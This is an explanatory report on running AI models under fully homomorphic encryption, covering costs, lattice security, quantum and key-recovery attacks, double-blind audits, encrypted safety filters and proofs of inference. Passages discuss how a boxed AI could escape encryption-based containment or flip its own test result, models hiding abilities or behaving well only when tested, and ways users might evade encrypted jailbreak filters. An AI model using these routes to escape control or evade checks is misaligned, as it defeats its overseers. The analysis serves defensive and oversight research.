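All the estimates are too low for a transformer because they leave out the extra time attention takes as the context grows. With 512 tokens, attention takes 0.15 seconds of the roughly 2.7 seconds that Cachemir spends on a layer. At 50,000 tokens, the average context length over the task, it would take about 15 seconds per layer. The 8-billion-weight agent would then need more than four days instead of 16 hours. By the end of the task, its encrypted cache would take up 1.7 terabytes, more than the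 memory of all eight B200s. A state-space model would avoid both problems, so for long tasks, changing the model's design may matter more than a faster chip.

### Forecasts for 2029

De Poorter hopes that special hardware will make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029. This is much easier than matching the price of an ordinary cloud service, because a company's own GPU costs money even when nobody uses it. A GPU at $4 an hour costs $96 a day, which would buy about 270,000 encrypted tokens at Belfort's estimate of 2,800 per dollar on a shared B200. If that estimate is right, encrypted AI would already save money for a company that needs fewer tokens than that a day and would otherwise keep a whole B200 for itself. A small model also runs on much cheaper cards, which lowers the threshold.

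With a further hundredfold improvement, $96 would buy 27 million encrypted tokens a day, about 5 per cent of what the GPU could produce without encryption. Belfort's aim is therefore plausible for companies that would leave their own hardware idle most of the time. A company that keeps its GPUs busy would still pay about twenty times as much per token with encryption, and more if unencrypted software keeps improving. But encrypted AI also benefits as small models become more capable, because users need fewer encrypted weights for the same task.

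Special hardware alone is unlikely to provide the hundredfold improvement. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists an EU-funded Belfort project to build a chip that runs FHE up to 2,000 times as fast as ordinary processors. The project description also says that FHE on those processors can be 100,000 times slower than ordinary computation, so even a 2,000-fold speedup would leave it 50 times slower. Compared with Cachemir's 160-fold gain from a GPU, the chip would be about 13 times as fast as an A100 and perhaps three times as fast as a B200. Belfort would need cheaper chips, better algorithms and models designed for encryption to provide the rest of the hundredfold improvement. A tenfold reduction in cost looks likely within a few years, because these gains multiply. A hundredfold reduction by 2029 would require nearly all of these improvements to succeed.

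Most of the optimistic forecasts come from companies that would profit from them. Belfort needs customers and investors before its chip exists. IBM's *Security Roadmap* also names 2029 as the year when FHE and trusted hardware will protect companies' data, but it gives no speed or price and describes its contents as goals that may change. Cornami's *Post-Quantum Private LLM* advertises encrypted language models "with no speed compromise", which no published measurement comes close to supporting. All these forecasts depend on Ring-LWE remaining secure, because switching to unstructured lattices would make every operation require far more computation.

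## Whether the encryption itself will hold

Nobody has proved that LWE and Ring-LWE are hard to solve, so cryptographers judge the security of FHE by the best known attacks. In November 2026, Anthropic published a much faster quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems, including versions of Ring-LWE. An attacker may not need a new algorithm if the owner of a key shares decrypted results carelessly or decrypts on a machine that leaks information.

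### What 128-bit security means

Designers choose their settings with a program called the lattice estimator. As Smart (2024), in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, explains, it works out how many operations each known attack would need for a given secret length, modulus and noise. Cryptographers usually accept the settings if the cheapest attack needs more than 2¹²⁸ operations on a conventional computer. For an attacker with a million machines, each performing a trillion operations a second, the work would take:

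| Security | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 128 bits | 11 trillion years |
| 100 bits | 40,000 years |
| 80 bits | 14 days |
| 64 bits | 18 seconds |

Themis probably has about 100 bits of security, so attackers can't break it today, but a better attack could make it breakable sooner than a system with 128 bits.

The main attacks treat the noisy equations as a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and look for an unusually short step between two points, which reveals the secret. They find it by repeatedly solving the same problem in smaller blocks. By a standard estimate, a block of dimension β takes about 2^(0.292β) operations, so 128-bit security means the attacker needs blocks of dimension about 438. A quantum computer lowers the 0.292 to about 0.265, which would leave about 116 bits of security. Until recently, this modest gain was roughly all that anyone expected from quantum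 attacks on lattices.

Smart points out that a larger modulus makes RSA harder to break but makes LWE easier to break if the noise stays the same. The toy scheme shows why. If errors lie between −5 and 5, one equation typically leaves 11 of the 1,024 possible keys. With a modulus of a million, it would leave 11 of a million. This is why FHE, with its very large modulus, needs such long polynomials. ML-KEM, the American standard for exchanging keys, uses a modulus of 3,329, while Smart's example for the FHE scheme BGV is about 2¹⁰²⁴.

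The proof that supports LWE does not cover these settings. Oded Regev showed in 2005 that LWE is as hard as the hardest cases of some well-studied lattice problems, provided that the noise is larger than 2√n, where n is the length of the secret. For a length of 65,536, the threshold is 512. By the same measure, Smart puts the noise in BGV at about 5, and CKKS uses similar amounts. Confidence in these schemes therefore comes from the record of failed attacks. Some CKKS systems also set most of the secret key's coefficients to zero to reduce the computation needed for bootstrapping. This leaves attackers fewer possible keys to consider, so the designers have to use a smaller modulus.

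### The quantum algorithm of November 2026

In unstructured LWE, every noisy equation has its own random coefficients. Ring-LWE gets many equations from one polynomial. For example, if polynomials have four coefficients and x⁴ equals −1, multiplying 3 + x + 4x² + 2x³ by x gives −2 + 3x + x² + 4x³. The first three coefficients move along one place, and the last moves to the front with its sign reversed. Each shift supplies another equation, so a polynomial with 65,536 coefficients replaces 4.3 billion separate random numbers.

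This regularity makes the encryption fast, but cryptographers have long worried that it might also help attackers. The new algorithm exploits it, although *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) says that the most practical attacks do not. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the algorithm with unreleased Claude models and published it on 30 November 2026.

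The algorithm applies to module lattices over power-of-two cyclotomic rings. These are the rings in the example above, where xⁿ equals −1 and the degree n is a power of two. The rank k is the number of polynomials in the secret. Ring-LWE has rank 1, and Module-LWE, a compromise between Ring-LWE and unstructured LWE, has a higher rank. Ignoring some smaller factors, the running time is

n^(poly(k) log n),

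where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in k.

For a fixed rank, the attack's running time is two raised to a power that grows with the square of log n. Doubling n from 32,768 to 65,536 raises log₂ n from 15 to 16, so the exponent grows by a factor of (16/15)², or about 14 per cent, whereas in an exponential attack it would double. The formula describes only how fast the running time grows and leaves out constants that may be enormous, so nobody can use it to calculate a security level.

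Anthropic had shared drafts on 16 November with independent cryptographers, several of whom belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts from universities and industry. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and of ML-DSA, the matching standard for digital signatures, under assumptions that favour the attacker. Previously known attacks need far fewer operations but are also impractical. Anthropic found no better attack for conventional computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Its other findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices.

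Experts differ on how much further the attack might go. Anthropic concluded from its own tests that the method could not become a real threat, but Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a Reuters report that the result had lowered the company's "long-term confidence" in the two standards. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will reduce the resources that practical attacks need. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, notes that researchers very often reduce constants like these. A few weeks of testing by the team that found the algorithm seems a weak reason to expect that nobody else will improve it much.

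CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time. They deserve attention because they run on conventional computers and don't need a quantum one. They use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. The improvement over exponential time can be very small. For example, if the exponent grew like n/log n instead of n, doubling n from 32,768 to 65,536 would multiply the exponent by 1.9 instead of 2. CIRG doesn't estimate how much computation these attacks would need at practical sizes.

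### Why FHE may be more exposed

CIRG's estimates of how much computation Anthropic's algorithm needs cover only the American standards, and nobody seems to have published an estimate for FHE settings. Any conclusion about FHE is therefore an inference from the formula.

The standards keep the degree n at 256 and raise the rank for higher security, with ML-KEM using ranks 2, 3 and 4. CKKS typically uses rank 1 and a degree near 65,536. The algorithm's advantage over older attacks grows with the degree, but a higher rank makes it much slower. In an update to his post that Tsai quotes, Aaronson says that the running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the threat may depend strongly on whether someone can reduce this dependence. Even without such an improvement, Ring-LWE would get little protection from the slowdown because its rank is 1.

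On the other hand, a large degree makes the new attack slower in absolute terms. Because of FHE's huge modulus, conventional attacks already need only about 2¹²⁸ operations despite the long polynomials, and a quantum attack matters only if it needs fewer. Nobody has published the constants that determine which effect is stronger for FHE. Ryan adds that the size of the modulus and the errors can determine whether an attack works at all. FHE differs from the standards in these settings, so CIRG's estimate for the standards gives little reassurance about CKKS.

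An earlier scare shows how much such details can matter. In April 2024, *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with certain ratios of modulus to noise, which would have affected unstructured lattices too. Smart worked out which schemes met its conditions. The attack appeared to apply to typical BGV settings, where the modulus had to exceed about n^2.6 and was about n^68. Schemes with the most levels would have been broken first. TFHE, which has much more noise, was outside the attack's range because its modulus had to exceed n^13.6 and was only about n^5.8. The ordinary encryption and signature standards were also outside the range.

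Chen withdrew the claim eight days after posting the paper. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found a mistake in the ninth step of the algorithm, and Chen could not fix it. During those eight days, nobody could say with confidence that CKKS or BGV would be secure against attack by a large quantum computer.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, advises designers to choose settings that can withstand better attacks found with AI. She co-founded Duality, which sells FHE products. Doubling the polynomials to 131,072 coefficients while keeping the modulus of Yu and colleagues would give roughly 256 bits of security against the older attacks. Each operation would take a little more than twice as long. The larger ciphertexts wouldn't make up for this, because a single token's 4,096 numbers would fill only a sixteenth of one, so a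 chatbot would run at about half its present speed. Doubling would add much less protection against Anthropic's algorithm, because the computation that attack needs grows so slowly as the polynomials get larger.

Designers could raise the rank instead, as the standards do. With rank 16 and degree 4,096, the secret would still have 65,536 coefficients. A ciphertext would have 17 short polynomials and hold 2,048 numbers, so each number would take 8.5 times as much space as it does now. Multiplying two ciphertexts would produce 136 different products of secret polynomials for key switching to remove, instead of one. The higher rank might stop the attack in its present form, but not an improved version that handled high ranks well.

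### The cost of giving up structure

Aaronson expects the field to fall back on unstructured lattices. He recalls asking in 2022 why cryptographers wouldn't accept larger keys in exchange for a problem with less structure to exploit, and never getting a fully satisfying answer. For ordinary encryption, larger keys are only a minor inconvenience. FrodoKEM, a key-exchange scheme based on unstructured LWE, has a public key of 9,616 bytes at its lowest security level, compared with 800 bytes for ML-KEM, but a browser can still download it without noticeable delay.

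FHE relies on the structure for much more than small keys. Packing and the number-theoretic transform both need polynomials. In the simplest unstructured scheme, a ciphertext is a list of n random numbers and one further number that hides a single message. With n = 65,536 and a modulus of 1,763 bits, this takes up

65,537 × 1,763 bits ≈ 14.4 megabytes

for one number. A packed CKKS ciphertext uses about 880 bytes for each number, so the unstructured version is about 16,000 times as large.

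Multiplication is even harder. In CKKS, the server needs only one evaluation key to remove the s² term from a product. In an unstructured scheme, the secret is a list of 65,536 separate numbers, and the product contains a term for every pair, about 2.1 billion in total. The server would need a ciphertext for each pair, or about 31 petabytes of evaluation keys for one user. Controlling noise would add to that.

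Nobody would build the scheme with those settings. Zvika Brakerski and Vinod Vaikuntanathan built FHE from unstructured LWE in 2011, and later researchers found more efficient methods, including ways to pack several messages together. Designers would also use a smaller modulus and allow fewer multiplications between refreshes, which would shorten the secret. TFHE already uses short unstructured ciphertexts for its data, with secrets of under 2,048 numbers in Smart's example, but current versions need a ring for fast bootstrapping. Some small calculations could remain practical with unstructured LWE. Encrypted language models already produce tens of thousands of times less output per GPU than ordinary ones, so another slowdown of this size would make them impractical.

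CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. The sender of an ordinary message can do this by encrypting it twice. This does not work for FHE, because the server could not compute on doubly encrypted data unless the second scheme was also fully homomorphic, and all practical fully homomorphic schemes rest on LWE or Ring-LWE.

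### Ciphertexts that somebody has kept

An attacker who cannot break a ciphertext today can store it and try again later. Ryan says this is why companies have adopted post-quantum encryption faster than post-quantum signatures. A signature scheme only has to resist the attacks that exist while people rely on it, but encryption has to keep a message secret for as long as its contents matter.

Under FHE, the user sends her ciphertexts directly to the party she does not trust, whereas an attacker targeting ordinary internet traffic must first intercept the message. Bel-0's requests are about half a megabyte each, so the server could store a billion of them on about 25 large hard drives. The server also receives the evaluation keys, and anyone who later recovered the secret key from them could read every prompt the user had encrypted under it. Changing keys often would limit the damage, but the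 user would have to upload tens of gigabytes again each time.

The danger from future attacks depends on how long the data must stay secret. A patient's diagnosis may be sensitive for fifty years. Model weights lose most of their commercial value within a few years, so an owner who encrypts them for a rented server needs a shorter guarantee. When a better attack appears, an owner can encrypt the data again with stronger settings, but this doesn't protect copies that others have already made.

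Trusted hardware has an advantage here. Users still send their data over encrypted connections that someone could record, but those connections can combine two kinds of encryption. An attacker who breaks into the chip years later finds nothing if the operator has deleted the data as promised.

### Decrypted results that reveal the key

CKKS has a weakness that an attacker can exploit without a quantum computer or any progress on lattice problems. Because CKKS does not round away the noise, a ciphertext and its exact decrypted result together give an equation for the secret key. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio turned this into an attack in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (2021).

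The toy ciphertext (300, 311) encrypts the number 1, but a CKKS-style scheme would decrypt it to 259, which still contains the error of 3. If the owner announces 259, the server can subtract it from 311 and learn that 300 times the key leaves a remainder of 52 when divided by 1,024. Only four of the 1,024 possible keys fit: 7, 263, 519 and 775. In real CKKS, the key and both parts of the ciphertext are polynomials, so one shared result can provide 65,536 exact equations for 65,536 unknowns. Li and Micciancio recovered secret keys this way from the main open-source libraries of the time, including Microsoft's SEAL and IBM's HElib.

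The attack is a risk only when the person who decrypts a result shares it, as happens in several of the proposed uses of FHE in AI. If the owner of encrypted weights decrypts a model's raw scores and sends them to customers, a customer colluding with someone inside the host company could recover the key and then the weights. An auditor who published exact test scores would take a similar risk. A user could also expose her key by sending the provider a bug report that contained the raw numbers.

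The remedy, as with threshold decryption, is to add fresh random noise before sharing a result. In *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (2022), Li, Micciancio and two colleagues proved that the right amount of noise makes sharing safe and that much less would be unsafe. The amount depends on the largest error the computation could have produced. In *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* (2024), Guo, Nabokov and colleagues recovered the key from a single result shared using OpenFHE, a widely used library, when the added noise was based on the typical error instead of the largest possible one.

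Typical errors are a poor guide because an attacker can choose an unusual computation. A hundred independent errors of size 3 usually add up to about 30 because they partly cancel, but a hundred copies of the same error add up to 300. Even so, *Leveled homomorphic encryption schemes for homomorphic encryption standard* reports that its worst-case bounds for BFV, BGV and CKKS lead to settings about as large as those from average-case bounds.

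Schemes that round away the noise can leak too, if decryption sometimes fails. Suppose a server in the toy scheme has an encryption of 0 with an error of 3. It adds up more and more copies of the ciphertext and watches whether the owner still gets 0. With 42 copies the total error is 126, which rounds away, but with 43 it is 129, and the owner reads 1. The server now knows that the original error was 3, which gives it an exact equation for the key. In 2024, two teams described practical attacks of this general kind on exact schemes. Designers can prevent them by making failures so unlikely that nobody will ever see one, provided that the server runs only the agreed computation.

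A dishonest server can do worse by skipping the computation and returning the pair (1, 0), which decrypts to minus the secret key. The owner would see a meaningless answer, and if she shared it, she would reveal the key. Adding a moderate amount of noise to the answer would not help, because in a scheme with a large modulus the server could return (1,000,000, 0), which multiplies the key by a million and makes it much larger than the noise. Her reactions to garbled answers could also leak the key gradually. A key with 65,536 coefficients of −1, 0 or 1 contains about 104,000 bits, so a server that learned one bit each time she retried would need about 104,000 retries to learn all of it. In practice it could stop earlier and recover the rest with a lattice attack.

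### The machine that holds the key

The device that encrypts and decrypts can reveal secrets through its power use, unlike an FHE server. In *RevEAL* (2022), Aydin, Karabulut and colleagues measured the power consumption of a small processor while it encrypted a message with an older version of SEAL. The program ran slightly different instructions depending on whether each random error it added was positive, negative or zero, which showed in the measurements. One recording reduced the work of finding the message from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2^4.4, or roughly twenty.

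The researchers had physical access to the processor, and programmers can remove this particular leak by writing code that takes the same steps for every value. Leaked errors are still dangerous, because an attacker who knows them can solve LWE with ordinary algebra, however large the polynomials are. For private inference, the device exposed to such leaks is the user's phone or laptop, where malware could read her prompts anyway. For encrypted weights or a boxed AI, it is the machine that holds the owner's key.

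### Cryptanalysis by AI

Cryptographers trust a problem when many skilled people have failed for years to solve it. AI systems now do some of the work of searching for attacks much faster. Anthropic reports that its Mythos model needed 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate signature scheme based on lattices. For a scheme with 128 bits of security, this would reduce the attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ operations to 2⁶⁴. Mythos also made attacks on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher for stored data, 200 to 800 times faster. Neither result affects software in use.

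Anthropic and OpenAI have since said, in a joint statement on 5 December, that researchers at each company had found flaws in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). These flaws are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies have not published their methods or named the affected systems. They say that the flaws do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. FHE belongs to the same lattice family as the main standards, so the flaws probably do not affect it either. They might matter more for trusted hardware, whose attestations usually depend on older kinds of signature.

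These advances weaken Christiano's case for containing an AI with encryption, which depends on the encryption being infeasible to break. The operators would have to judge in advance whether it is, using attacks found by people and weaker AI systems. An AI dangerous enough to need containment might find much better attacks.

Even with a better attack, the AI could get out only if somebody outside ran the attack, perhaps a thief with a copy of the ciphertext and help from another powerful AI. If operators deleted every copy when the run ended, the encryption would need to hold only for weeks, whereas encryption protecting private medical prompts may need to hold for decades. But a practical attack would undo Christiano's proof that no physical signal can escape. It would not affect the version of the box that uses MPC.

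The boxed AI could also exploit ordinary errors in the calculation. If the operators used CKKS, they would test the AI's output with polynomial approximations that are reliable only within a fixed range. An AI that controlled the test's inputs might push them outside that range and turn a 0 into a 1. An exact scheme with checks that no value can overflow would be safer, though CKKS is faster for neural networks.

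AI can also give people better reasons to trust encryption. CIRG considers it meaningful evidence of security when AI fails to find better attacks on mainstream unstructured-lattice systems, and it urges AI companies to publish which systems their models failed to break and how much effort went into trying. Such reports would be especially useful for FHE, because the analyses published so far focus on the standards, which use much smaller moduli and degrees. Until someone has tested rank 1 and degree 65,536 as thoroughly, the 128-bit security claimed for encrypted language models is a better measure of their resistance to conventional attacks than of their resistance to a future quantum computer.

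## Whether encryption helps or hinders oversight of AI

Unless someone breaks it, fully homomorphic encryption hides prompts and answers from everyone without the key, including staff who look for misuse. But an outside auditor could also use it to test a company's model without showing the company the questions.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

An evaluator who tests a model through its developer's service has to send the developer the questions, and the developer may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer who knew a test could train a model to behave safely only on that test, or to hide abilities that the test measures. Evaluators could keep their questions secret by running the model themselves, but developers seldom give outsiders the weights.

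*FHE for Open Model Audits* (2024), a proposal by an AI researcher who calls himself a beginner in FHE, would let both sides keep their secrets. For a multiple-choice test, it could work like this:

1. The evaluator and the developer create a public key together and split the secret key between them (threshold decryption).
2. The evaluator encrypts the questions and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer runs its model on the ciphertexts, on its own servers, and returns encrypted answers.
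4. The two sides compute the score under encryption.
5. Each side contributes its share of the key, and they decrypt only the score.

To compute the score, they write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and zeros for the rest. Multiplying the model's answer by the correct one, position by position, and adding up the products gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise:

| Question | Model's answer | Correct answer | Sum of products |
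|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The total is 2, and nobody learns which question the model got wrong. The scoring uses only one level, but written answers would be much harder to score because a second model would have to grade them under encryption.

Both sides could cheat. The proposal gives little detail on how, so the methods described here are inferred from how FHE works. In step 3, the developer could run a safer model than the one it sells, and the ciphertexts would not reveal the switch. If the developer already had the encrypted answer key, it could add encryptions of zero to disguise it and return it as the model's answers, getting a perfect score without reading the test. The evaluator should release the answer key only after receiving the answers. In step 4, a developer that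 computed the score alone could encrypt a high number with the public key instead, so both sides should do the calculation and compare the resulting ciphertexts.

The evaluator might try to learn more than the score. With the whole secret key, it could decrypt every answer and perhaps use the answers to train a rival model. Splitting the key between the evaluator and the developer prevents this, as long as the developer checks that the last ciphertext contains only the score. A test of 100 questions has 101 possible scores, so the score reveals less than seven bits about the model. But splitting the key also lets either side block the decryption. Whoever contributes their share last can work out the score first, and a developer that disliked the score could then withhold its share. The developer should therefore contribute its share first. The proposal also calls for a law that requires companies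 to obtain certificates from an approved evaluator. The companies would pay the evaluator, which might then be reluctant to fail them.

Decrypting only the score prevents the evaluator from seeing whether a wrong answer was dangerous or merely clumsy. Encryption also hides the test from the developer's staff but not from the model, which still processes the same words. A model that behaves better when a prompt looks like a test would therefore do so under FHE too.

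Audits suit FHE better than chatbots do, because nobody is waiting for a reply and all the questions can use the same key. At Bel-0's speed and $4 per GPU-hour, a thousand answers of 100 tokens would take eight GPUs about 18 hours and cost about $570. But in *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20 systems that run language models under CKKS and found none with more than 8 billion weights. If the cost grew in proportion to size, the same test would cost about $71,000 for a model with a trillion weights. The 2024 proposal calls the scheme impracticable because each test would need its own scoring program and each model a new key. Both problems seem minor compared with running a frontier model under encryption.

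Some audits don't require running the model. To check a lending model for bias, for example, an auditor could multiply each encrypted decision (1 for approval) by an encrypted 1 or 0 for membership of a group, then add up the products to count that group's approvals. VaultBytes Innovations' *Encrypted regulatory audit primitives for AI systems under FHE-CKKS depth-6* describes six such statistics, including measures of fairness and calibration, that need at most six levels and no bootstrapping. The auditor still has to trust the company to supply genuine records.

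### Audits that have taken place

The pilots so far have used trusted hardware instead of FHE. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The participants loaded GPT-2 and five rows of a biology data set into a protected server with an H100. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds of the 28-minute process, and the participants spent the rest preparing and approving the code. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the model and the data were both public, so there were no real secrets to protect.

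Google DeepMind announced a trial of double-blind AI evaluations in August 2026. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the evaluators could not see the Gemini model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. AVERI, an auditing institute, used prompts that the benchmark group MLCommons had never shown to any model. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

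*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which each side checks the server's attestation, uploads its secrets and reviews the other's code. The server runs nothing until both approve. Either side can hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the server. The server then releases the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down. In this case, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them, so they learned much more than a score.

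Trask and colleagues report some gaps in the trial. Google's code relied on so many proprietary functions that AVERI could not inspect all of it, and AVERI accepted this. Google also ran the service that signed and verified the attestation. Trusted hardware is supposed to be secure because the cloud company and the chipmaker would have to collude to read the data, but here Google was both the cloud company and the company under test. FHE would have removed that weakness, since Google would have held only ciphertexts. An evaluator might reasonably accept the extra computation for a small model and a very sensitive test, but trusted hardware was the only practical choice for Gemini.

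An audit also provides little information about the model customers use if the developer later replaces or compresses the audited one. In the protocol of *Attestable Audits* (2025), the hardware attests that a compressed model came from a particular original, and a second attestation links the audit result to the compressed version.

### A filter that runs under encryption

Companies that run chatbots look for misuse by reading prompts and answers, mostly with automated filters. A server can run such a filter under FHE and apply the verdict without being able to read it. As in Christiano's box, the server multiplies every number in the answer by an encrypted verdict, v, which is 1 if the request is acceptable and 0 if it is not. If the answer consists of words 52 and 17 in the model's vocabulary, the user decrypts those two numbers when v is 1 and two zeros when v is 0.

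Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, built a system that returns a standard refusal, R, in place of the zeros. For an answer Y, it computes

vY + (1 − v)R.

In a four-word vocabulary, the answer could be the first word, (1, 0, 0, 0), and the refusal the last, (0, 0, 0, 1). CKKS computes the filter's decision v only approximately, so v may come out as 0.01 instead of 0. The user then decrypts (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99). Her device displays the refusal, but she can tell from the 0.01 which word the filter suppressed. Min and colleagues therefore add random noise in proportion to 1 − v. In their example, the user gets (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94), in which the refusal is still clearly the largest entry but the noise hides the trace of the answer.

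A user might overcome the noise by sending the same prompt many times and averaging the results. With noise of about 0.12, some 900 repetitions would reduce the average noise to 0.004 and reveal a trace of 0.01. A trace of 0.0001 would require about nine million. This attack is inferred and has not been demonstrated, but it suggests that the filter's polynomial has to be very accurate and that the provider should limit repeated requests.

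Min and colleagues tested three existing filters on Llama-3-8B with 2,215 attempts to get harmful answers and 1,805 harmless prompts:

| Filter | What it examines | Attempts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Extra GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.0% | – | – |
| Llama Guard | The prompt, with a second model | 7.1% | 1.83% | 140 GiB |
| JBShield | The model's internal numbers | 11.0% | 0.06% | 5 GiB |
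| GradSafe | How the weights would have to change to make the model comply | 10.8% | 0.17% | 110 GiB |

(The success rates are averages over six kinds of attack.)

The encrypted filters gave the same results as the unencrypted versions in 99.7 per cent of cases. They ran on a second GPU while the model wrote its answer, so users didn't have to wait longer. However, the filters are weak with or without encryption. Llama Guard reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 13 to 2 per cent, but barely reduced that of attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages (from 16.3 to 16.2 per cent).

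The tests also assumed that users follow the encryption protocol. A user who doesn't could try other attacks, though these too are inferences. If her device looks up the list of numbers for each token, she could encrypt lists that match no real token and tune them to get past the filter. If her device chooses each token of the model's answer, she could write the opening herself so that the answer starts by agreeing to help. Bel-0 prevents the second attack by choosing tokens on the server.

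### What the provider no longer learns

Under FHE, the provider never learns that its filter has refused a request. Min and colleagues note that operators of ordinary services can fall back on reading conversations themselves, and that FHE rules this out. They don't say so, but it follows that the provider can't close the accounts of people who repeatedly send requests the filter refuses, investigate what those people wanted, or use their attempts to improve the filter.

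Closing accounts makes an imperfect filter much more effective. Suppose a filter stops nine out of ten harmful prompts and each attempt is independent. An attacker who can try 50 versions of a request has a 99.5 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If the provider closes the account at the third refusal, the chance falls to 27 per cent. Under FHE, the attacker gets all 50 attempts, and more if she can afford them.

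The provider could recover part of this without reading prompts. As in the fingerprint example, it could require each user to send back the decrypted verdict with a zero-knowledge proof, which would reveal one bit per request. Alternatively, the server could keep an encrypted count of each account's refusals and multiply all further answers by zero once the count reached three, closing the account without anyone at the company knowing. No published system seems to do either, and both would punish innocent users. At Llama Guard's error rate, someone who sent only harmless prompts would reach three refusals after about 160 prompts. The provider could not check whether those refusals were mistaken unless the user showed it her prompts.

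Neither method would help the provider investigate. If a user were planning an attack, the provider would at most know that a filter had refused some of her requests. Trusted hardware allows a compromise, because the program inside the chip could send flagged conversations to human reviewers and keep the rest secret, under rules that users could inspect in advance.

Advocates of private inference could answer this objection in several ways, inferred here from their general case. Anyone can already download an open-weight model, train away its refusals and run it unwatched. Every large model that researchers have run under FHE is open-weight, so encrypted services currently give criminals nothing new. Bel-0 would also be slow and expensive for someone who could run the same model at home.

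Many of a provider's safeguards also work under encryption. Training a model to refuse works as well under FHE as without it, and even with no filter, only 11 per cent of the attacks on Llama-3-8B produced harmful answers. A provider can still check customers' identities and limit their usage, and it could offer encryption only to hospitals and other vetted customers. Any conversation that a company can read can also be stolen or obtained with a search warrant.

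The argument from open-weight models is convincing for the models that FHE can run today. It would fail for a model that was much better than any open one at, say, designing weapons, because the developer's control over who uses that model would offer some protection. Such a model would currently be far too large to run under FHE at an acceptable price, so the conflict between encryption and oversight is mostly a future problem. A provider could reasonably offer encryption for any model whose weights it would be willing to publish.

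### Proving which model ran

With or without FHE, users have to trust that the server ran the promised model and applied the promised filter. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs that can show which model ran without revealing its weights.

With a cryptographic proof, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights. It then attaches to each answer a proof that the answer came from those weights. Checking can take far less work than repeating the computation. Suppose a provider claims that

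(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50),

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. The checker picks a random list, such as (1, 2). Multiplying the second matrix by it gives (17, 23), and multiplying the first matrix by that gives (63, 143). The claimed result times (1, 2) is also (63, 143). If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 145. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of the idea, so that the checker does not need the matrices at all.

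These proofs have become much faster. *ZKTorch* (2025) needed ten minutes for GPT-2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, at six and a half minutes for a model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion weights in a minute and a half on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic for a model with 400 billion weights.

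| System | Model | Time to make a proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | GPT-2 | 599 seconds | 12 seconds | – |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 0.2 megabytes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds | 141 megabytes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | – | 19 megabytes |

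FlashProve and Sable use different hardware and prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply, including any random choices. FlashProve hides the model's weights, but Sable is not zero-knowledge, so each of its proofs reveals a little about the computation. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, and recommends Sable for open models. Sable also requires the provider to run an integer-only version of the model, whose most likely next token matches the original's in 86.3 per cent of positions.

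Making a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its whole-number model. That is a lot of computation to add to every chat message, but it is practical for a sample of them. It is also far less than the slowdown for Bel-0, which produces about 1/29,000 as much output per GPU as an ordinary server. For now, a provider needs much less computation to prove what it did than to avoid seeing the prompt.

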